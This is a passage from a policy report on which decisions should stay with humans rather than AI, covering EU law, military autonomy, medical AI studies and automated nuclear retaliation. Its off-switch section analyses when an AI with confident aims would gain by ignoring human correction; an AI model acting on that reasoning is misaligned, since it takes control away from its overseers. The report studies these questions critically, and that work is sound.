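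One way to combine the answers is to reserve a decision for people when a mistake would be grave and irreversible and either the values are contested or a person must answer for the judgment itself. This rule follows the arguments more closely than adding up scores, which would let several minor considerations outweigh a grave one and bring back the trade-offs that the constraint was meant to exclude. Scale and the difficulty of taking the decision back strengthen the case for reserving it. Lack of time does not exempt a decision, but people then have to decide earlier or change the situation so that they have longer.

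| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Possible scale | Contested values? | Must a person answer for it? | Time to deliberate | Can people withdraw the delegation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | No | Millions of deaths | Yes | Yes | Minutes, sometimes days | Not once weapons are in flight | Reserve |
| Short-range missile defence | No, if it hits an aircraft | From a few deaths to hundreds | Little | Yes | Seconds | Yes, between attacks | Delegate firing, reserve activation and limits |
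| Criminal sentencing | Partly, on appeal | One person per case, thousands in all | Yes | Yes | Days or weeks | Yes | Reserve |
| Cancer diagnosis | Often, with a second test | One patient per case, thousands in all | Little | For choosing the tool | Usually days | Yes | Delegate, leave treatment to the patient |
| Power-grid balancing | Usually, within hours | Up to millions without power | Only over who loses power first | For the rules | Seconds or less | Yes, if operators keep their skills | Delegate, reserve the order of cuts |

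Missile defence is a difficult case because nearly every consideration favours a human decision, but there is too little time for one. If a missile will hit a ship in fifteen seconds, a rule that an officer must approve each shot would either get the crew killed or lead the officer to approve everything without looking. The captain can instead decide beforehand when to activate the system, in which area and against which kinds of object, and can switch it off when a passenger aircraft comes near.

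The same solution would not work for nuclear retaliation, even though a president could decide in peacetime that a machine should fire back when certain sensors report certain things, and could then say that a person had made the decision. The captain knows roughly what the defence system will do in the next hour, but the president would be choosing the response to a war whose causes and participants nobody yet knows, and the right response depends on them. Also, the ship has only fifteen seconds to respond to an incoming missile whatever the navy does, whereas part of the time pressure in a nuclear crisis comes from a policy of launch-on-warning. A country whose weapons can survive a first strike can wait, so the shortage of time is a reason to change the policy.

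Sentencing passes the test less clearly than a nuclear launch does, because a higher court can shorten a sentence, although it can't give back the years already served. The values are also contested, since people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much punishment a crime deserves. But this is also the case in which human judges might be more biased than a program. The rule allows a program to show a judge how far a proposed sentence departs from sentences in similar cases, which would provide some of the consistency of letting the program decide.

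Cancer diagnosis and grid balancing each include a smaller decision reserved for humans. In cancer care, it is the choice of treatment, because only the patient can say whether a few more months of life are worth a harsh therapy. On the grid, no human can match supply to demand from second to second, but if there is not enough electricity, somebody has to choose whether a factory or a residential district loses power first. Officials can decide and publish that order in advance, and the system can then carry it out.

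Two people could accept all six questions in the test and still disagree about the answers, for example over whether a blackout that kills several people in hospital counts as reversible. The test does at least make clear what they disagree about.

### Requirements for military systems

The most detailed humanist demands about weapons are in paragraphs 199 and 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where Leo XIV says that a general appeal to ethics is not enough and sets three criteria. The chain of responsibility must be identifiable and include the people who design, train, authorise and use a system. Speed must never be the most important consideration in an irreversible decision in war. People must identify and protect civilians, because technology that lets someone attack without seeing a human face makes violence easier.

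He derives three requirements from these criteria that he calls non-negotiable. Investigators must be able to reconstruct how a decision was made, so that nobody can blame "the machine". The decision to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Countries need a shared framework, including at the international level, to curb the arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they depend on.

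An engineer could implement most of these criteria. Reconstruction requires tamper-proof records of what the sensors reported, what the software recommended and who approved it. Responsibility requires a named person to authorise each use. The speed criterion could become a minimum delay before any strike that is not urgent. "Self-aware" is harder to specify, but it would at least rule out an operator who does not know that a recommendation came from software.

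Leo's second requirement is stricter than the rule in the table. He says people may not delegate the decision to use lethal force to automated processes. A defence system that destroys only unmanned missiles might comply, because it kills nobody. If it might also fire at a crewed aircraft, a case Leo does not discuss, the captain's earlier decision to activate it may not count as the control he demands.

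Leo also wants engineers to go beyond restrictions and instil values and sound judgment in AI systems as far as possible, so that the systems help people listen to their own consciences. A human order would still be necessary, but the software could provide another safeguard, for instance by pointing out that a target is next to a school.

### Levels of authorisation

Other writers sort decisions by risk. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose three levels:

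| Risk | Their examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Data entry, basic customer support | AI alone |
| Moderate | Shopping suggestions, content moderation | AI proposes, under mandatory human supervision |
| High | Surgical robots, autonomous weapons | A person, with AI only as support |

They add that human authority must include the power to change the result. If a doctor disputes a program's diagnosis, the program must provide a way to correct it, and the correction must take effect. An interface that records the doctor's objection and then proceeds as before would not meet this requirement.

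These levels are easy for an organisation to adopt, but risk alone is a poor guide to who should decide. Grid balancing is high-risk, so a person would have the final say over adjustments made too fast for anyone to react. In content moderation, people can't supervise every proposal if a platform handles millions of posts a day, and if they supervise only a sample, AI decides the rest. Liu and Xu recognise part of the difficulty, since they also want systems to match what people can understand. A company using their levels would need to add the question about time.

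### Two European laws

European law contains two of the best-known general rules on human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the current law as a general ban with exceptions, such as when a contract requires the automated decision or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

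This is close to a constraint, but it does not create reserved decisions, because a person can consent to let the machine decide. The word "solely" also leaves a gap, because a company may try to escape the rule by having a clerk approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In this report's terms, such a score has decisive control even if the agency presents it as advice.

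In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would no longer treat automated decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that the May 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, restored the "right not to be subject" wording but kept much of the Commission's rewrite.

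The Commission had also wanted to establish that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made it. The May draft moved that point to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding. Barczentewicz, who favours lighter regulation, thinks this makes the law less clear. It would be a modest gain for anyone who wants to keep people involved in such decisions, because the contract exception could otherwise grow to cover almost any online service.

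The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the position as a simplification of data, privacy and cyber reporting rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. The institutions cannot begin final negotiations until Parliament does, and the old Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

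Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it.

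Apart from that special case, Article 14 is a rule about supervision, and it allows the person to be only on the loop. It therefore suits grid balancing better than Article 22 does, but gives weaker protection in sentencing. A recital to the AI Act states that final judicial decisions must remain a human activity, but recitals are not binding.

Companies also have longer to comply than the Act originally gave them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments delaying key obligations took effect on 27 July 2026. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Barczentewicz gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A diagnostic system could therefore be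 in use at a hospital for well over a year before Article 14 applies to it.

Neither law covers the standard example, nuclear weapons. The AI Act exempts military systems, and the GDPR protects people when somebody processes their data, which has little to do with the danger to the inhabitants of a target city. Rules for them have to come from national laws and international pledges.

### What AI companies tell their models

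Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. It considers giving them high-stakes power that people could not take back a much larger step, which it wants to avoid for now wherever possible. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec include the principle that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped.

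Anthropic's distinction corresponds to whether people could withdraw a delegation. But "for now" and "wherever possible" allow a later transfer, so on this point the policy is more like a very high penalty than a constraint. The constitution does contain constraints elsewhere, in a short list of things that Claude must never do whatever the apparent benefit, including helping a group to seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. Neither company's document lists decisions that people must make themselves, and neither could bind a government that builds its own system.

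A company can also put a constraint in a contract. The Global Call for AI Red Lines reports that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same limits. A restriction like this binds only one supplier, so the customer can look for another that doesn't impose it.

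### Flourishing as an objective

All of these rules restrict what AI may decide. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, start from the other half of the humanist framework and propose making flourishing something that AI systems optimise. They write the usual objective of a commercial system as maximising Π, which stands for profit, engagement, efficiency or output. They would replace it with

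$$\alpha \Pi + \beta F$$

where F is flourishing and α and β are weights. F is itself a weighted sum of six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. As advanced AI makes goods abundant, they expect β to approach 1, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim. For that to follow, α would also have to shrink, and they do not say how it would.

They also define a "return on flourishing" as the change in F divided by the resources spent. This lets a company or government compare projects by their effect on people, which financial return does not measure.

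The proposal meets a need, since a hospital or an employer cannot learn from prohibitions what to use AI *for*. But although Ruan and colleagues include agency in their general description of flourishing, they do not make it a separate dimension. It appears only in scattered indicators, such as "meaningful economic choice" under financial well-being.

Suppose the six dimensions have equal weight, and an AI system takes over most of the choices in people's lives. This raises their physical, emotional and financial scores by 12 points each and lowers their relational and spiritual scores by 6 points each. F rises by (36 − 12)/6 = 4 points, so a system that maximised F would take over those choices.

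An AI system designed to promote human flourishing can become paternalistic. Laukkonen and colleagues warn of systems that contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push users toward a narrow set of values and describe the pressure as benevolent. They object to treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise, because people should direct their own lives. Their standard of consented guidance also allows for people who want a system that simply follows instructions.

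Ruan and colleagues anticipate part of the problem. They say their formula is not a ready-made reward function, and they would approve a project only if it meets five conditions:

1. The overall return on flourishing is positive, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed beforehand.
3. No group suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result survives different weights, measures and time horizons.
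5. No feasible alternative does better.

They illustrate this with an imaginary company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning. The project does not pass automatically, and the company has to redesign it, for instance by leaving workers real decisions to make. They add that the organisation that deploys a system should not set the thresholds alone, though who else may define flourishing is a difficult question.

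Their thresholds are constraints, and they would stop some of the paternalism in the example with six dimensions, but they would not keep humans in control of a nuclear launch. If an AI system made accidental war less likely, it could improve all six scores and harm no group, and none of the scores measures who gives the order. Ruan and colleagues do say that maximising flourishing must not override rights and duties, but this would protect the launch decision only if someone first established that people have a right or a duty to make it. Adding agency as a seventh dimension would not be enough either, because a large gain in safety could outweigh it. Agency would need a minimum level that no gain elsewhere could compensate for, which would again be a constraint.

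## The view that whoever decides better should have control

Leaving a decision to people leads to worse outcomes when a machine would have decided better. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. An automatic warning system instructed one crew to climb, while the air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, told the same crew to descend. The crew obeyed the controller, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules now generally require pilots to follow the warning system when the two conflict.

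The performance view applies the same reasoning to decisions in general. Its supporters would give control to whoever is expected to get the best results, whether a person, a machine or a combination. They have no preference for machines as such, and would return control to people if they began to do better. But they think that it is wrong to let people die to keep a human in charge, and that anyone who disagrees must be able to explain why to the families of the dead.

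### Noise and the laws of war

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide errors of judgment into bias and noise. Bias is error in a consistent direction, such as a judge's harshness toward one group of defendants, and noise is scatter. In *Noise* they describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. These errors do not cancel out, because overcharging one customer does not make up for undercharging another. A person's judgment also varies from hour to hour, so a doctor at the end of a night shift may miss what she would have noticed at the start. A simple formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, so it can beat experts even if it uses less information than they do.

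Large language models are less consistent than formulas, since rewording a question can change the answer. Consistency can also be dangerous, because a faulty program repeats its mistake in every hospital that uses it, while different doctors make partly different mistakes. Supporters of the performance view can accept this, but they then have to compare the worst results as well as the average ones.

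The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the military version of the argument in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10 percent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Only 40 percent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. A robot feels no anger or fear, and its commanders can risk losing it, so it could hold fire until it had identified its target. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He expected robots to eventually do better than soldiers, though not to be perfect, and he supported a moratorium until they could.

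Arkin's argument is strongest for plain crimes, such as shooting prisoners. It is weaker for proportionality, the rule that harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lives and military advantage have no common scale, so it is hard to see what test could show that a robot applies the rule better than an officer. Arkin's robots would also need an honest commander. Soldiers sometimes commit atrocities against orders, but they can also refuse an order to commit one. With robots, a commander who wanted a massacre could have the governor removed.

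### Doctors compared with AI

Medicine provides better evidence than war, because doctors can often establish afterwards which diagnosis was right. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared o1, a model that OpenAI released in December 2024, with two experienced physicians on 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. At triage, when little information was available, o1 gave the right or nearly the right diagnosis in 65.8 percent of cases, and the physicians did so in 54.4 and 48.1 percent. By admission to the hospital, o1's lead had narrowed, with 79.7 percent against the physicians' 75.9 and 68.4 percent.

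This was a hard test that used real, untidy records, and the model is now old. But the task was to give a second opinion. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors mainly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and that an accurate diagnosis is only part of that.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the system that Suleyman praised, has faced a fairer comparison in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. The system uses one language model to play five doctors, one of whom looks for flaws in the diagnosis that the others favour. The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The person or system being tested must ask for each piece of information, choose which tests to order and decide when to commit to a diagnosis (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025).

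In the 2025 version, the doctors worked without textbooks, colleagues or AI tools and scored about 20 percent, according to Medical Economics. In the published study, doctors could look things up. They scored about 36 percent and the system about 83 percent, according to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from the restrictions on the doctors, but a large gap remains. The patients were still simulated. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers next plan to test the system's triage in the waiting room of a Boston emergency department.

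AI probably decides better than physicians in unusual cases. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found that physicians became less accurate as diseases became rarer, while the researchers' AI system did not. AI has also done better on primary care. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with several systems on 150 cases. Physicians scored 66.9 out of 100 for their choice of examinations and tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 90.3. Reviewers judged 20.7 percent of the physicians' answers poor or very poor, against 4.7 percent of Claude's. If that difference carried over to a clinic with 10,000 patients a year, 1,600 more of them would get poor advice from physicians than from Claude.

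Google's Gemini scored 72.1 on the same scale, not far above the physicians. Someone who thinks the better decision-maker should have control therefore has to compare particular systems, and repeat the comparison when the developer changes the model.

An AI that answers written cases well may not make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomised trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan facilities. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0 percent of the others, a difference that was not significant. The AI was safe but brought no clear benefit. However, it only advised clinicians, who may not have used the advice well.

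### When people and AI decide together

If people with AI advice reliably did better than either alone, the best decider would include a person, and there would be little dispute over control. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

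The average combines two very different results. Adding the AI improved on people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. Two of the tasks below come from one of those experiments. The third comes from a randomised trial of 50 physicians described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and its score for GPT-4 alone comes from Brodeur and colleagues.

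| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Reasoning about six medical cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI. People who are worse than the AI tend to overrule it at the wrong times. The value of advice can also vary widely between tasks. The AI began 18 points ahead in both the hotel and medical tasks, but advice closed 14 of those points for the hotel reviews and only 2 for the medical cases.

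Even with newer AI, people and AI working together still do worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. But in the smaller set of 171 results that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the human researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or army.

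In Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. AI advice can also help people who lack expertise. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, AI support raised the share of correct decisions by non-specialists from 60 to 85 percent.

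These results suggest that a person with a good adviser will not always do nearly as well as the adviser, but they do not show that the person should give up control of the decision. Almost all the older experiments measured performance on a task with a known goal, and none of them could test whether a person would notice that the system had the wrong goal.

### Human control as insurance

Someone who cares only about results can still want a person in control, because the AI system may be pursuing the wrong aims. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of this. A robot is considering an action whose value to people is U. The robot does not know U, which may be negative. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to stop it.

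Acting is worth the expected value E[U], and stopping is worth 0. Suppose first that the person judges perfectly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to her is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$$

The value of max(U,0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or stopping. It is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative, because the person allows the action when U is positive and prevents it when U is negative.

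Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. A government can use the same calculation to decide whether a system should need permission, but the government has to use its own estimate of how good the system's proposed action would be. A system with the wrong aims may be confident that a harmful action is good, so its estimate would be useless as a check.

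If a robot knows exactly what a person wants and she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers could make a robot more willing to defer by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful.

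### Three cases with a fallible person

Suppose that an action has a probability p of a good result worth G, and otherwise causes a loss of B. A person who errs with probability e blocks that share of the good actions and allows the same share of the bad ones. Deferring to her is worth

$$p(1-e)G-(1-p)eB$$

The table uses an error rate of 20 percent.

| Possible results | Act | Defer | Stop | Best choice |
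|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | −2 | 3.2 | 0 | Defer |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | 7 | 6.8 | 0 | Act |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% of −10,000 | −90.1 | −12.1 | 0 | Stop |

In the first case, good actions that the person allows add 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8. Bad actions that she fails to stop subtract 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.6, which leaves 3.2. Without her, the system would do more harm than good.

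In the second case, the person is just as competent, but the system has improved. It now proposes so few bad actions that she does more harm by mistakenly blocking good ones than she prevents by blocking bad ones. The two options are equally good when the system is right about 89 percent of the time. Above that, her control does more harm than good, so this argument for human control weakens as AI systems get better.

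The third case most resembles a nuclear launch. The person reduces the expected loss from about 90 to about 12, but she still lets through one disaster in five. Doing nothing is better than trusting either of them. Deferring to her would be better than doing nothing only if she erred less than about 9 percent of the time.

Better systems would eventually change this result too. With the same person and stakes, deferring becomes better than stopping once the chance of disaster falls below about 1 in 250, and acting without her becomes best below about 1 in 4,000. The performance view therefore supports a ban on automated launch only until the estimated risk falls far enough.

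The figures depend on three assumptions. The first is that people err as often when the stakes are high as when they are low. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used a model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If a person in their model wrongly blocks the +10 action 20 percent of the time, she wrongly allows the −20 action only about 6 percent of the time, and the −10,000 action almost never. Deferring would then be the best choice in both the second and third cases, worth about 7.1 and 7.9. Their model seems right for careless mistakes, since people take more care when more is at stake. But extra care does not correct a false radar picture or give a president another ten minutes, so a constant error rate may be the better model of a launch decision under attack.

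The calculation also assumes that the person can judge the action independently of the system. If she sees only what the system shows her, she may approve its worst proposals. In the first case, deferring would be worth nothing if she still allowed 80 percent of the good actions but also allowed 60 percent of the bad ones. If she approved everything, the result would be the same as having no person involved.

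Finally, stopping is worth 0 only if doing nothing is safe, and it isn't safe for a ship with a missile approaching. Whether a country that detects a nuclear attack would lose much by holding fire depends mainly on whether its weapons would survive and what retaliation would achieve.

### Where the humanist reply succeeds

In the off-switch game, a person's decision is useful only as information about U. Humanists reply that making the decision can also have value of its own. This is easy to defend when the person and the system decide almost equally well. The system's advantage in the second case is only 0.2, so anyone who gives even slight weight to human agency would leave the decision with the person. If the gap is large, humanists have to explain what people gain from deciding that is worth the extra harm.

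Tasioulas accepts that they gain very little in cancer diagnosis. The performance view is right in this case, provided that trials with real patients confirm that the AI system diagnoses better than doctors. It may even justify not requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis, because a doctor who overrules a better system can make the result worse.

The humanist objection to this view succeeds when a patient is choosing her treatment, because which treatment is better depends partly on how she wants to live. An AI system might predict her choice accurately, but that would not give it the authority to choose for her.

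Criminal sentencing falls between these cases. Anyone who claims that a program sentences better than a judge is assuming something about what punishment is for. The performance view therefore gives a good reason to use software to check judges' decisions, but not to replace judges.

With lethal weapons, the humanist reply is strongest where a soldier's refusal could prevent a crime by the government, and weaker where a frightened soldier would shoot but a machine would hold fire. An army could use Arkin's governor to block unlawful shots by soldiers as well as by robots, and still require a person to authorise each attack. This would provide some of the benefit he hoped for without giving a machine the power to kill.

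For nuclear launch, the two views currently lead to nearly the same policy. Testers would need about 12,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system's rate of disaster was below 1 in 4,000. Real nuclear crises are far too rare for that, and simulated crises would reproduce any mistakes their designers made about real ones. A careful supporter of the performance view should therefore refuse to automate the launch, and should also object to letting one hurried president order it within minutes.

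Humanists and supporters of the performance view would disagree about who should control nuclear launches only if somebody could prove that an AI system was safer than any human arrangement, including one in which nobody could launch quickly. Supporters of the performance view would then give the system control. Humanists could still object that citizens would be unable to take back control before a mistake killed them, but they would be asking those citizens to accept a higher risk of nuclear war.

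## The view that automated nuclear retaliation strengthens deterrence

Deterrence theory offers a reason to automate nuclear retaliation even if the machine's judgment is no better than a person's. A country deters an attack by threatening to punish it, and the threat fails if the adversary expects the country's leaders to back down, which a machine would not do. Very few scholars want any country to build such a machine, but a government could find the argument attractive even if it recognized the limits of AI's judgment.

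### Why a machine could make a threat believable

Suppose country A destroys most of country B's cities. B had threatened to destroy A's cities in return, but doing so now would save almost nobody in B and might provoke another attack on the survivors. B's leaders would have little to gain from retaliating, so A may expect them to hold back. Threats over smaller matters are even harder to believe. If B threatens nuclear war over a border district and A can strike back, carrying out the threat would lead to B's own destruction.

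The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a country can make such a threat believable by giving up some control over what happens next. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to get him away from it. Another standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, provided that the other driver sees this and can still steer.

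Governments can take similar risks by putting missiles on high alert or letting generals launch them, but in both cases somebody still has to choose to fire. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the published version of the same research, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could remove that choice. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

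Automation could also help when leaders would be willing to retaliate but are dead. A simple model separates the two problems. An attacker expects to gain G from its attack and to lose L if the victim retaliates, which has probability p. The attack is worth G − pL, so a rational attacker holds back when

$$p > \frac{G}{L}, \qquad p = s \times c \times w$$

Here, s is the chance that enough weapons survive, c is the chance that an order could reach them, and w is the chance that somebody would give that order. The numbers below are invented.

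| Arrangement | Weapons survive (s) | An order could get through (c) | Somebody gives it (w) | Chance of retaliation (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Backup communications, human decision | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% |
| Backup communications, automatic launch | 90% | 80% | 100% | 72% |

If the attacker would lose fifty times as much as it could gain, a 2 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it, and all three arrangements work. Automatic launch matters only if the attacker is much harder to deter. For example, a government that expects to be attacked within hours may think it has little to lose by striking first, and might hold back only if it thought retaliation was more likely than not.

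### Perimeter and the officers it kept

The usual precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers call "Dead Hand". Soviet planners feared an attack that would kill the country's leaders and cut their links to the missiles. Engineers began work on Perimeter in the 1970s, and it entered service in January 1985. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, describes how it was meant to work:

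1. After detecting a missile attack, the political leadership puts the system into combat mode.
2. Officers in a protected command post watch for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the leadership and the General Staff.
3. If both happen, the officers gain the authority to order retaliation.
4. If they give the order, special missiles take off with radio equipment in place of warheads and broadcast launch codes to the nuclear missiles that have survived.

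Most of the automation therefore comes after the human decision. The surviving missiles launch when they receive the codes, without any action by their crews. In a test in November 1984, a command missile relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew toward a target area in Kamchatka.

The American analyst Bruce Blair revealed that test, and the system itself, in a newspaper article. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described an apparatus that could launch thousands of warheads automatically and needed only a small team for "certain mechanical procedures". Much of the system's reputation as a doomsday machine probably comes from this description. But Khodorkovsky reports that Blair's source, Colonel Valery Yarynich, later made clear that the people in the command post had the final decision.

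Soviet officials considered a design that would have launched the command missiles automatically unless somebody stopped the countdown in time. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), planners abandoned the design because they might have been unable to stop it. Accounts of what they built still differ. *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes declassified interviews with former officials that raise the possibility of a fully automatic system, but also doubts about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The better-supported account is that the Soviet version relied on a human decision. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, says there is no documentary evidence that it ever ran without one.

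Today's system may be different. *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (Danwatch, September 2026) used military procurement records to show that Russia had greatly expanded a command bunker in the Urals since 2018. Podvig told The Insider that "reactivated" was the wrong word, because Russia had never switched anything off. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop Perimeter, has written in a military newspaper that Russia can now retaliate in either an "automated" or an "automatic" mode. Khodorkovsky explains that a person makes the final decision in the automated mode, but in the automatic mode nobody needs to decide anything after the leadership has switched the system on.

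Khalin is in a position to know, but he describes a technical capability and does not say that Russia's leaders intend to use it. A country without an automatic system might also publish such a claim to make its adversaries fear one.

The United States dealt with the same fear by trusting more people. Blair (2014) describes declassified documents in which successive presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders would not do this, because it went against their centralised political culture. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* stresses that a person had to decide to use them.

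### The proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need to automate its nuclear response because new weapons were leaving presidents too little time. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive within six minutes of its launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection. An attack could therefore kill the president or destroy the communications system before anybody gave an order.

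Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the launch. They said this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

They also discussed three alternatives: building forces that could absorb a first strike, striking first if intelligence indicated a coming attack, and placing weapons close enough to adversaries to give them equally little time. They said they mainly wanted the problem of time taken seriously, whichever solution the country chose. After widespread criticism, Lowther repeated in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that AI was only one of four options. He objected that critics expected perfection from AI but not from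 people, and thought that AI would need several layers of safeguards, as human command does.

Lowther was still defending automatic retaliation in 2025. In an interview for Politico's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), reprinted by Kritik Bakis, he said that presidents should work through scenarios in peacetime and that engineers should program the presidents' choices into the system. If the system lost contact with the president, it would respond automatically. Lowther said that Perimeter does the same, but his description omits the officers in the bunker.

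His best point is that presidents get almost no practice. He said no president since Reagan had taken part in nuclear war games, and that five minutes before a possible attack is a terrible time to start learning. But this is a reason for presidents to rehearse, which they could do without giving the launch decision to an automated system.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the claim about warning time. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle, the Avangard, is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long flight, so it would give the president more warning, though less idea of where it would land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach a command base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could surprise Washington, but they could already do so during the Cold War. O'Brien seems right that the danger is mostly old, but Lowther and McGiffin could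 reply that the United States never solved it.

### Experiments on British legislators and the public

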